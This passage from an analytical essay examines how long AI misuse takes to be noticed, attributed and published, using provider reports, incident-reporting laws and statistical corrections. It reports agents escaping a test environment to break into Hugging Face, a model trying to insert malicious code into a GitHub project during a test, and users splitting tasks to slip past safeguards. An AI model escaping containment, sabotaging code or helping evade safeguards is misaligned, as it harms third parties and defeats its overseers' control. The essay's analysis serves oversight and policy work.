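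Resale occasionally lets a provider see misuse it would otherwise have missed. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period without telling them. One customer, which Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, thought it was using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of a particular individual. Anthropic saw this work only because Moonshot had sent it to Claude.

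Users can also divide a project into pieces that look harmless. The Yemeni weapons team spread its work over many sessions, as did others developing weapons software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did less well when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks. A Russian procurement manager's requests for price quotes and supplier lists were each ordinary, and the offence was in where the goods were going.

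When someone spreads misuse across several companies' models, no provider sees all of it. The Mexican attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, and the dating app studio used other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the 2025 espionage campaign that it could see only the use of Claude. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan campaign shows, but someone must first notice part of the misuse.

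### How long ordinary intruders stay hidden

Computer security has a longer record of measuring a similar delay, called dwell time, which is the number of days between an intruder's entry into a victim's network and the discovery of the intrusion. *M-Trends*, a yearly report from Google's incident response business, Mandiant, covers intrusions that Mandiant investigated. The 2025 edition gives a median dwell time of 11 days for 2024, compared with 416 days for 2011.

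The median time to discovery was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves, 26 days when an outsider told them, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom demand. The rise of ransomware therefore explains some of the fall in the median since 2011, because extortionists, unlike spies, eventually want the victim to notice.

Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. This is similar to Mandiant's median dwell time, but dwell time is measured separately for each victim, whereas a campaign's noticing delay is measured from its first success against anyone. Suppose an attacker breaks into one organisation a week for half a year and each discovers the break-in after 11 days. The median dwell time is 11 days throughout. The campaign goes unnoticed only until the first victim discovers its break-in, although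 it may take much longer before anyone realises that the break-ins are connected.

A provider has an advantage in noticing misuse because it can connect attacks on many victims through the account behind them. But when an attacker needs three hours to take over a victim's cloud systems, noticing after 11 days or two weeks is far too late to prevent the theft and mainly protects later victims.

### Why detected cases give the wrong delay

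All of these figures come from detected cases. Martin observes that Anthropic's September report lacks broader figures on how much misuse the company detects, and nobody knows how much it misses. Anthropic also chose its case studies because they were notable and novel, so they are even less typical.

A simple model shows how far the known cases can mislead. Suppose that on each day of an operation there is a chance $h$ that someone notices it, and that nobody notices it once it has ended. An operation that would last $L$ days if left alone then has this probability of discovery:

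$$P(\text{noticed}) = 1 - (1 - h)^L$$

With $h$ at 2 percent, observers notice 2 percent of one-day operations, 45 percent of those lasting 30 days and 87 percent of those lasting 100. Out of 100 one-day operations and 100 that would last 100 days, observers would on average notice 2 of the short ones and 87 of the long ones, and they would take about 34 days on average to notice those 89. They would miss the other 111. Although half of the 200 operations lasted only a day, an analyst who had only the known cases would conclude that most misuse lasts a long time and that it usually comes to light in about a month.

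In practice, observers find some operations after they have ended, through logs or victims, so the true share missed could be smaller. The daily chance of discovery also differs between operations, and is presumably lower for a careful spy than for someone who leaves a server open. This biases the known delays toward short ones, because the people who are hardest to catch account for few or none of the known cases.

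Searching a fixed period has a similar effect. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search would find any project active at some point in those 30 days. A project lasting 120 days is nearly five times as likely to overlap with the period as one lasting a single day, because it could have started within a span of 150 days instead of 31. Short projects, such as the one-hour grant application, will be scarce in the results even if they are common.

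A report also leaves out the slowest discoveries, those made after its reporting period ends. A case that began in mid-May 2026 could appear in Anthropic's September report only if the company found and disrupted it by the end of August. If Anthropic had not found the drone-swarm team until December, the report would have omitted that case, and the omission alone would have made the reported delays look shorter. The effect is strongest for the newest models, because any misuse of them discovered so far must have been discovered quickly.

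## Establishing who did it and with what, and telling the public

The attribution delay lasts until investigators know who acted, which model that person used and how much it helped. Even then, they may not know what the person intended.

Few responses to a dangerous use of a model have to wait until all the facts are established. A provider can close an account as soon as it knows that the user broke its rules, and a software maker can repair a flaw without knowing who was about to exploit it. But prosecutors need to know who did it. Anyone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to keep available mostly needs to know how much the model helped, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

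### Who acted

Establishing who did it can mean identifying the person at the keyboard, the group that person belongs to, or whoever is paying them. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. It also knew that one member of the group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group's automated tools scouted foreign governments. But Anthropic names no sponsor, and it reports that the operators concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The students might have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or practising their skills.

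Sometimes investigators have the attacker's tools and still can't name the attacker. In November 2026 Google described exploit_agent, a system that automatically turned newly published security fixes into attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found it on an exposed server, next to data stolen from victims. Comments in one file were in Russian, but that is weak evidence of who ran the system, since anyone can write Russian comments or copy a file that contains them.

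The system was also connected to several models, some hosted and some running locally, so no one can tell from the server alone which model wrote a given attack. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google neither named the operator nor established that the stolen data came from the system's attacks. Only the operator's intent is reasonably clear, because a label in a configuration file said the keys for the models were for "auto-exploitation".

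### Google's zero-day case

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one that criminals had planned to use against many targets at once. It bypassed the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, though the attackers would still have needed a valid password.

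Google has high confidence that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. Its evidence is mostly the style of the code, which had tutorial-like explanations, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. The score is the strongest sign, because security organisations rate a flaw after someone has reported it, and nobody had reported this one. Language models often make up such details, and a criminal would have little reason to.

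However, the code's style is evidence only of who wrote it. A skilled person could have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the attack. Google's argument about the discovery rests on the kind of flaw it was. The tool's programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, while language models are good at spotting them. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but people find mistakes like this too. Google's high confidence seems better justified for the writing than for the discovery.

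The model remains unidentified. Google does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, but does not explain how it ruled Gemini out. One way would be to search its logs for similar code. Other providers could do the same if they kept the relevant records, but there would be no such records if the criminals used an open-weight model.

It is less clear whether Google knows who the criminals were. The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026) calls the attacker unknown. But Google's own report calls the group "prominent" cybercriminals, so its analysts probably have a name for them and chose not to publish it.

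These gaps didn't delay the response. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and worked with it on a fix. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack.

### PromptLock: the right model and the wrong story

Identifying the model was the easy part of the PromptLock case. On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Its analysts had found samples on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files people upload. ESET could name the model at once because the program was written to send its instructions to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released exactly three weeks earlier.

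ESET did not know who had written PromptLock or why. It said the program looked like a proof of concept and that ESET had seen no attacks using it, but some news coverage treated PromptLock as a new criminal weapon. The Bitcoin address for the ransom was another sign that it was not one, because the address appeared to belong to Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor and an extortionist would never have collected the money.

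About a week later ESET updated its account, because researchers at New York University had recognised the program as their own prototype. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), states that they deployed what they generated only in controlled test environments and released no usable ransomware. But they had uploaded files to VirusTotal during testing, which caused a false alarm.

PromptLock was a university research project, not misuse, so it doesn't show how soon criminals started using gpt-oss-20b. If nobody had corrected the story, lists of AI misuse would have included it as a case with an onset delay of at most three weeks. A provider with logs might have recognised the project sooner, but gpt-oss-20b runs on its users' own machines.

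### How much the model helped

Investigators observe only what happened with the model, so to judge its uplift they have to estimate what would have happened without it. They can, for example, look at what the same people did before they had the model, or at what similar groups manage without one. Anthropic looks at how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. It judges that a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns in 2026 that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This may well be right, but it is an expert's estimate of something nobody observed.

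OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operations use several companies' models. This makes uplift harder to estimate, because each provider can estimate only its own model's share. The total could be large even if every provider reports a small uplift, and no provider could add up the shares.

### Scientists whose intent is unknown

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily or escape the immune system. Similar research can help develop vaccines. The application presented the scientists as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though its classifier appeared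 to have blocked every exchange connected with the request.

The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to models in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many were virologists, and they had links to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and passed its findings to other AI companies and to governments. The platform's operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit some of the chikungunya group's research documents, and Anthropic inferred from these that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

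Anthropic had therefore learned a good deal about who these people were and what they were doing, but it does not claim they meant harm. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, saying that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could put them in danger.

In two other cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to help design toxins on a computer. Their stated aims were largely medical, which is believable because doctors use botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat migraines and muscle spasms. One of the researchers told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which substances were involved. This could be a sign of a weapons programme, although scientists also have innocent reasons to be vague about unpublished work. Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through by design, since they mainly exist to stop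 novices from getting help with known biological weapons.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases in May 2026 for using Claude from a region it does not serve, which was much easier to prove than a hostile purpose. A ban is therefore poor evidence of intent, and counting banned accounts as attempted weapons work gives too high a number.

Even a scientist's honest answer might not reveal what the work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. A provider that read every message such a researcher wrote would find no intent to cause harm.

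Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are usually not very sophisticated. If so, the biological cases in which intent is easy to establish will mostly involve amateurs, and the intent behind more worrying programmes will tend to remain ambiguous.

### The anthrax letters

Finding out who carried out an attack can take years, even when investigators have physical evidence and extensive resources. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, 16 days after the earliest postmark.

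Finding the sender took far longer. In 2002 the US attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and in 2008 the government settled with him for 5.8 million dollars. That August the Justice Department announced that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself a week earlier, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores had come from.

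If the August 2008 announcement counts as the attribution, the delay was 2,498 days, more than 150 times as long as it took to notice the attack. Health officials recommended preventive antibiotics to about 10,000 people while the sender was still unknown.

If an attacker used a hosted model to prepare, the provider might hold a record of the preparations, but investigators would have to request it before the provider deleted it. Investigators took years to focus on Ivins, and a provider that keeps ordinary conversations for weeks or months would have deleted them by then.

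### How long publishers wait

Companies usually publish misuse cases in batches. Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 included biological cases it had found about four months earlier, in May. Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers activity from the last quarter of 2025. Google observed a case in the second quarter of 2026 and made it public in September (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*). In November, it wrote about an attacker it had tracked from late August to early October (Kumari, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*).

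OpenAI has published its general reports roughly every four months. Its report of 25 February 2026 describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister.

| Publisher and case | What happened on the starting date | Starting date | Wait until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bird flu and chikungunya | Anthropic discovered the case | May 2026 | 15 to 19 weeks |
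| Anthropic, oldest cases in the September report | Anthropic disrupted the activity | December 2025 | 36 to 40 weeks |
| Google, February report | Attackers were active | October to December 2025 | 6 to 19 weeks |
| Google, case in the September report | Google observed the activity | April to June 2026 | 10 to 23 weeks |
| Google, attacker in the November report | Google tracked the attacker | Late August to early October 2026 | About 6 to 12 weeks |
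| OpenAI, Chinese influence operator | The user made the request | Mid-October 2025 | About 19 weeks |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because they start at different points. Only the bird flu and chikungunya row measures the reporting delay as defined here, starting when the company noticed the case. The December row starts when Anthropic disrupted the cases, which it must have noticed earlier, so the true delay is a little longer. Google's February figure and OpenAI's figure start with the activity, so they include any time before the company noticed.

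Much of the difference comes from the publishing schedule. Suppose a report covers $T$ months, the cases are spread evenly over that period, and the company publishes $d$ months after the period ends. Then

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{T}{2} + d.$$

Anthropic's September report covered nine months and came out about ten days after they ended, so the average wait before a case was published was close to five months. Google's February report covered three months and came out six weeks after they ended, so the average wait was about three months. Anthropic finished its report much faster, but its average wait was longer because the report covered a period three times as long.

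A company can publish an important enough case separately from its regular reports. Anthropic did this with the 2025 espionage campaign, about two months after detecting it. Google published the zero-day case in one of its regular reports and did not say when it had found the exploit.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

The best reason to wait is that an early announcement could help attackers. If Google had described the zero-day flaw before a fix was available, other criminals could have used it. Google still has not named the affected tool, which protects anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

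Investigators may also learn more by keeping quiet. Anthropic writes that its earlier findings became clearer from what the chikungunya platform's operator did after the first bans. Publishing at once might have led the operator to be more careful. This reason only applies while an investigation is going on, so it can't explain why a finished case from December would wait until September.

Announcements can also be wrong. ESET's announcement of PromptLock needed correcting within about a week, though the mistake did little damage. False alarms can do more harm when there are many of them. After the developers of the programming language PHP released fixes for two serious flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work appeared online. Help Net Security reports that defenders had to check each one.

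Some attacks are over long before a quarterly report comes out, so its warning comes too late to help the victims. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, explains that criminals tend to use zero-days quickly and against many victims at once. Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, so they struggle to keep a flaw secret for long.

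Public warnings matter most to organisations that nobody has warned privately. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about attackers using Artex, the open-source tool behind the theft of model access keys that autumn. The attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. The alert came 11 to 15 weeks after the earliest use the FBI mentions, and organisations that relied on it were unprepared during that time.

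Outsiders can also check a company's account once it is published, but only if it contains enough detail. Combs quotes a user of X in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* who complained that Anthropic's claims cannot be verified. The complaint is fair for the biological cases, because Anthropic removed, with good reason, nearly everything that an outsider could check. For hacking cases, Anthropic does publish technical traces, such as attackers' network addresses, which other companies can compare with their own records.

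### Legal deadlines

A few laws now set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York's RAISE Act has a shorter standard deadline of 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

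The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 defines this deadline in days for companies that sign it.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who gets the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
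| New York, RAISE Act | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | A new AI office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly summary |
| EU Code of Practice | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports |

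National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms that both New York deadlines were still in place at the end of November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will not be able to request them. The office that receives the reports issues the yearly summary, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) explains. The public could therefore remain unaware of a January incident for a year, even if the company reported it within three days.

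None of these deadlines starts running until somebody notices the incident. The European one starts only when the company knows that its model was involved, so time spent identifying the model does not count toward it. If nobody identifies the model, as in Google's zero-day case so far, no deadline applies to its developer.

The American laws also cover very little misuse. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer. Misuse must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, to qualify. Cyberattacks count only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

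An AI-assisted repeat of the anthrax letters, with 22 people killed or sickened, would fall short of the casualty threshold. So would every biological case in Anthropic's September report, since none is known to have hurt anyone. An attack in which a hacker closely directed the model might fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. The European code covers more, because a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach is enough.

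The first prominent test of SB 53 came from an accident. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The agents were not serving an outside user, so this was not misuse of a released model, but the case shows how the law works in practice. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July.

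A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had told the public about it voluntarily. It also let outside researchers investigate, on condition that they did not examine how well the company had responded. They looked at 18 days of activity from late June to mid-July, although OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour as early as May. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November under public nuisance and unfair competition law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

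Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected or dangerous capabilities before anyone is hurt. They argue that existing laws mostly produce reports of disasters that governments would hear about anyway. This is persuasive for incidents with many casualties, although even then a report could reveal that a model played a role nobody had suspected. Broader rules would bring in more trivial reports and take up investigators' time during an emergency. In response, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a brief notice first and the details later.

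California may move in this direction. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to advise within two months on changes to the state's AI laws. One proposal would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to losses of control like the Hugging Face attack (Random Lengths News, 2026, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*). That would still leave out most deliberate misuse by customers. Two laws that Newsom signed earlier that month concern who may audit AI companies, and SB 53's 15-day deadline still applies.

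### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, between 225 and 254 days before the attack, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence.

OpenAI had therefore noticed the danger many months before the shooting, and people had read the conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. The company decided not to because its standard for contacting the authorities was a credible and imminent plan to hurt someone, and it did not see one. It contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

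By the definition used so far, the noticing delay ended in June, because OpenAI was able to act and did. But it could only take away the account. The police could have visited the attacker, and a court could have restricted access to guns. For them, the delay lasted until somebody told them, and nobody did before the attack. Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would not have required OpenAI to tell them, because threatening conversations do not count as a critical safety incident.

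A tip might not have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and they had once taken guns away and later returned them. A high threshold for reporting can also be defended, because many people write about violence without intending any. OpenAI argued that reporting too readily would invade users' privacy and could distress young people and their families. But a standard that requires an imminent plan will miss people who are months away from acting, when there is the most time to intervene.

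OpenAI later told the Canadian government that under its revised rules it would have referred the account to the police. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. The company discovered that account only after the police released the attacker's name.

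## What it means when no misuse has been reported yet

A model released last month will usually have fewer known misuses than one released last year, even if people misuse both at the same rate. Part of the difference is real, because people have had less time to misuse the newer model. The rest appears only because a smaller share of the newer model's misuse has come to light so far.

### Why the newest cases are missing

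Statisticians call it right truncation when recent events are missing from the data because their reports have not arrived. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains the problem using records of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in those records only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in less than five. Averaging the recorded times from first symptoms to death would therefore make the disease appear to kill faster than it did.

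Side effects of medicines are a closer parallel to AI misuse, because their delays are measured from the start of treatment, much as delays here are measured from a model's release. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* corrects for the fact that the data can include only reactions that have happened by the day of the analysis. For the same reason, every known delay for a three-month-old model is three months or less.

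According to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, the bias is largest when an epidemic is growing, because many of the infections are recent. If AI misuse is growing too, the known cases will understate the delays most during that growth, which is also when people most want to know them.

Statistical methods can only partly correct for this. If some delays are longer than the whole period observed, we can't tell from the data how common they are. Seaman and colleagues show that a curve can fit the observed delays perfectly and still be wrong about the longer ones. They warn that some patients may form a separate group with much longer delays, such as very ill people whom doctors keep alive on ventilators. Careful spies could be such a group among AI misusers, and a curve fitted to delays in detecting extortionists would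 not capture their longer delays.

### How epidemiologists correct for late reports

Health agencies have this problem because their newest case counts are always incomplete. They use nowcasting, which estimates how many events have happened but have not yet been reported. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to the insurance industry, where the unreported events were claims. Epidemiologists adopted it for AIDS in the 1980s and 1990s.

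Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose that every misuse becomes public within three months, and that an analyst has these counts at the start of April:

| Month of misuse | Public within one month | Within two months | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| February | 12 | 18 | Not yet known |
| March | 11 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) calls this shape a reporting triangle, and the aim is to estimate the counts still missing from it. The latest totals are 20 for January, 18 for February and 11 for March. The January and February counts together grew by half between the first month of reporting and the second, from 22 to 33, and January's then grew by a third. If the later counts grow in the same way, February will end at 24 and March at 22. That would mean misuse hardly changed, and the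 sharp fall in the latest totals is due to reporting delay.

The same correction can be written as a division:

$$\text{estimated true count} = \frac{\text{count reported so far}}{\text{share of reports expected by now}}$$

Cyberattacks can take years to become public, as did a major 2014 breach at the hotel company Marriott that was not public until 2018. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) adjusts for such delays in a database of cyberattacks on companies. The raw counts fell in recent months, but the corrected counts rose.

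The correction was only roughly right. Sangari and Dallal used the data available at the end of 2017 to estimate what the database would contain a year later, and their estimates for the more recent months were too low. When they repeated this a year later, most estimates were too high. One difficulty was that the delays kept changing. Among incidents that companies discovered quickly, the average delay grew from under 60 days before 2016 to around 140 in early 2018.

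Nowcasts are also less reliable when few reports arrive early. McGough and colleagues tested their method on influenza-like illness in the United States, where about 82 percent of cases were reported in the week they occurred, and on dengue fever in Puerto Rico, where about 4 percent were. The relative error was eight times as large for dengue. When 4 percent of cases are reported early, a simple estimate multiplies the number of early reports by 25, so one report more or less changes the estimate by 25 cases.

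If nobody has reported any misuse, dividing doesn't help, because zero divided by any share is zero. An older nowcasting method that McGough and colleagues used for comparison made no estimate for 45 percent of the dengue weeks for this reason. Their own method could make estimates for those weeks because dengue cases come from earlier dengue cases, so the preceding weeks contain information. A new AI model has no preceding weeks, so any estimate has to start from a judgement of how likely misuse was in the first place.

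### How much silence should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The example below rests on two assumptions, neither of them a measurement:

- Before looking for reports, an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone has dangerously misused the model since its release.
- If someone has, the time until the public learns of it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six months. This means that whatever is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing in every month.

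For simplicity, the clock starts at release. The chance that a misuse is still hidden after $t$ months is then $e^{-t/6}$. If there was no misuse, silence is certain, leaving aside false alarms like PromptLock. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.30 \times e^{-t/6}}{0.30 \times e^{-t/6} + 0.70 \times 1}$$

After three months, $e^{-3/6}$ is 0.607, so the probability is 0.182 divided by 0.882, or about 21 percent. After twelve months, $e^{-12/6}$ is 0.135, so the probability is 0.041 divided by 0.741, or about 5 percent.

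A third assumption is that half of all misuse can never be seen by anyone who would report it. The chance that a misuse is still unreported after $t$ months then becomes $0.5 + 0.5e^{-t/6}$, which is 0.568 at twelve months. If no report has appeared by then, the probability that misuse has occurred is 0.170 divided by 0.870, or about 20 percent.

| Months of silence | Probability of misuse if all of it surfaces eventually | Probability if half never does |
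|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21% | 26% |
| 6 | 14% | 23% |
| 12 | 5% | 20% |
| 24 | Under 1% | 18% |

In the right-hand column, the probability never falls below about 18 percent, no matter how long we go without a report of misuse. After the first year, nearly all the remaining doubt is about misuse that nobody could have reported, and waiting longer does not reduce that doubt.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes all misuse happened on the day of release. If misuse was equally likely on any day of the twelve months, some of it would be too recent to have surfaced. Even if all misuse surfaces eventually, a year without reports would then lower the 30 percent estimate only to about 16 percent.

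How much a period of silence should lower the estimate depends on how reporting delays are distributed, as well as on their average. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how long incidents took to be reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news stories. For self-driving cars the mean delay was 170 days, close to the six months assumed above. But the curve they fitted has a median of only about 17 days, because most reports came quickly and a few came very late. If delays in the original example followed that curve, three months of silence would lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 10 percent, and another nine months would lower it only to about 5 percent. Early silence would therefore reduce the estimate more than the exponential distribution implies, and later silence would reduce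 it less.

The two curves may not fit secret misuse, because car crashes and popular deepfakes are public. For popular deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day since 2021.

A lack of reports is also much better evidence against common misuse than against rare misuse. If half of misuse is invisible, a single misuse on the day of release has an 80 percent chance of still being unknown three months later. If ten unrelated groups had misused the model that day, the chance that all ten are still unknown would be about 11 percent. So a few months without reports can make it unlikely that criminals are using a model routinely, while hardly affecting the chance that one capable group has used it once, which is the main concern for catastrophic use.

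### The silence around Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's strongest models are an example. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that questions about cybersecurity and biology would go to a different model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of these safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to approved organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reported that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, had been available to selected companies since April.

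In its September 2026 report, Anthropic states that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models through August. For other kinds of misuse, it says only that none of the cases in the report involved these models, with one exception. Since the report covers only selected cases, Anthropic may have found lesser misuse that it did not write about.

The exception was an attempt by Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, to copy Fable's hacking skills through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

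People had been able to misuse these models for about 66 of the 84 days between their release and the end of August. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced on 12 June that the company was switching off both new models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates their return to 1 July. Customers therefore lost 18 full days of access.

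| Model | Who could use it | Days available up to 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 124 to 153, depending on the day in April |
| Fable 5 | The general public | 66 |
| Mythos 5 | Approved organisations | About 66 |

A lack of reported misuse may mean that the safeguards worked. Zhipu's retreat is the best evidence for this, because Anthropic could see someone try, fail and go elsewhere. The bird flu researcher who worked with two of Anthropic's weakest models fits the same pattern. Another Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, and none succeeded.

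Anthropic could also see more of what people did with Fable than with its other models, because it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days instead of agreeing not to store their requests. Before the launch, outside testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

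However, sending dangerous questions to Opus 4.8 also affects the misuse statistics. If someone using Fable asks for help with an attack and gets a useful answer from Opus, the case may be counted as misuse of Opus and left out of Fable's record.

The other possible explanation is that 66 days was too short for misuse to come to light. On 1 May 2025, 66 days after Claude Code's preview, Anthropic had not yet identified the extortion operation it later found being run with Claude Code. The first confirmed attack in the espionage campaign came four months after that date. A fair comparison between Fable and older models would count only the misuse that had come to light by the same age, but Anthropic does not publish those figures.

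News about these models can also arrive late. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The safeguards of the public models were off, and this was not misuse by a customer. The Institute and Anthropic did not publish their accounts until 23 October, six weeks after the report that had found Mythos free of malicious activity.

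Two months without reported misuse can establish little, as the example's numbers show. With the same 30 percent prior, and misuse equally likely on each of the 66 days, public silence until the end of August lowers the probability only to about 26 percent if misuse takes six months on average to be reported. Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than public silence because the company was describing its own searches and did not have to wait for anyone to publish. If it notices misuse after a month on average, its statement lowers the probability to about 15 percent, or to 23 percent if it cannot detect half of misuse.

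Both readings are probably partly true. Zhipu's failure is good evidence that the safeguards hindered people who needed many answers about hacking. It is weaker evidence that they would hinder a patient user who needs only a few, and the absence of other cases adds little. For Mythos, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic chose the users. We can't infer what criminals would do with the model from the fact that none of those users turned out to be criminals in five months.

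### What an honest estimate would need

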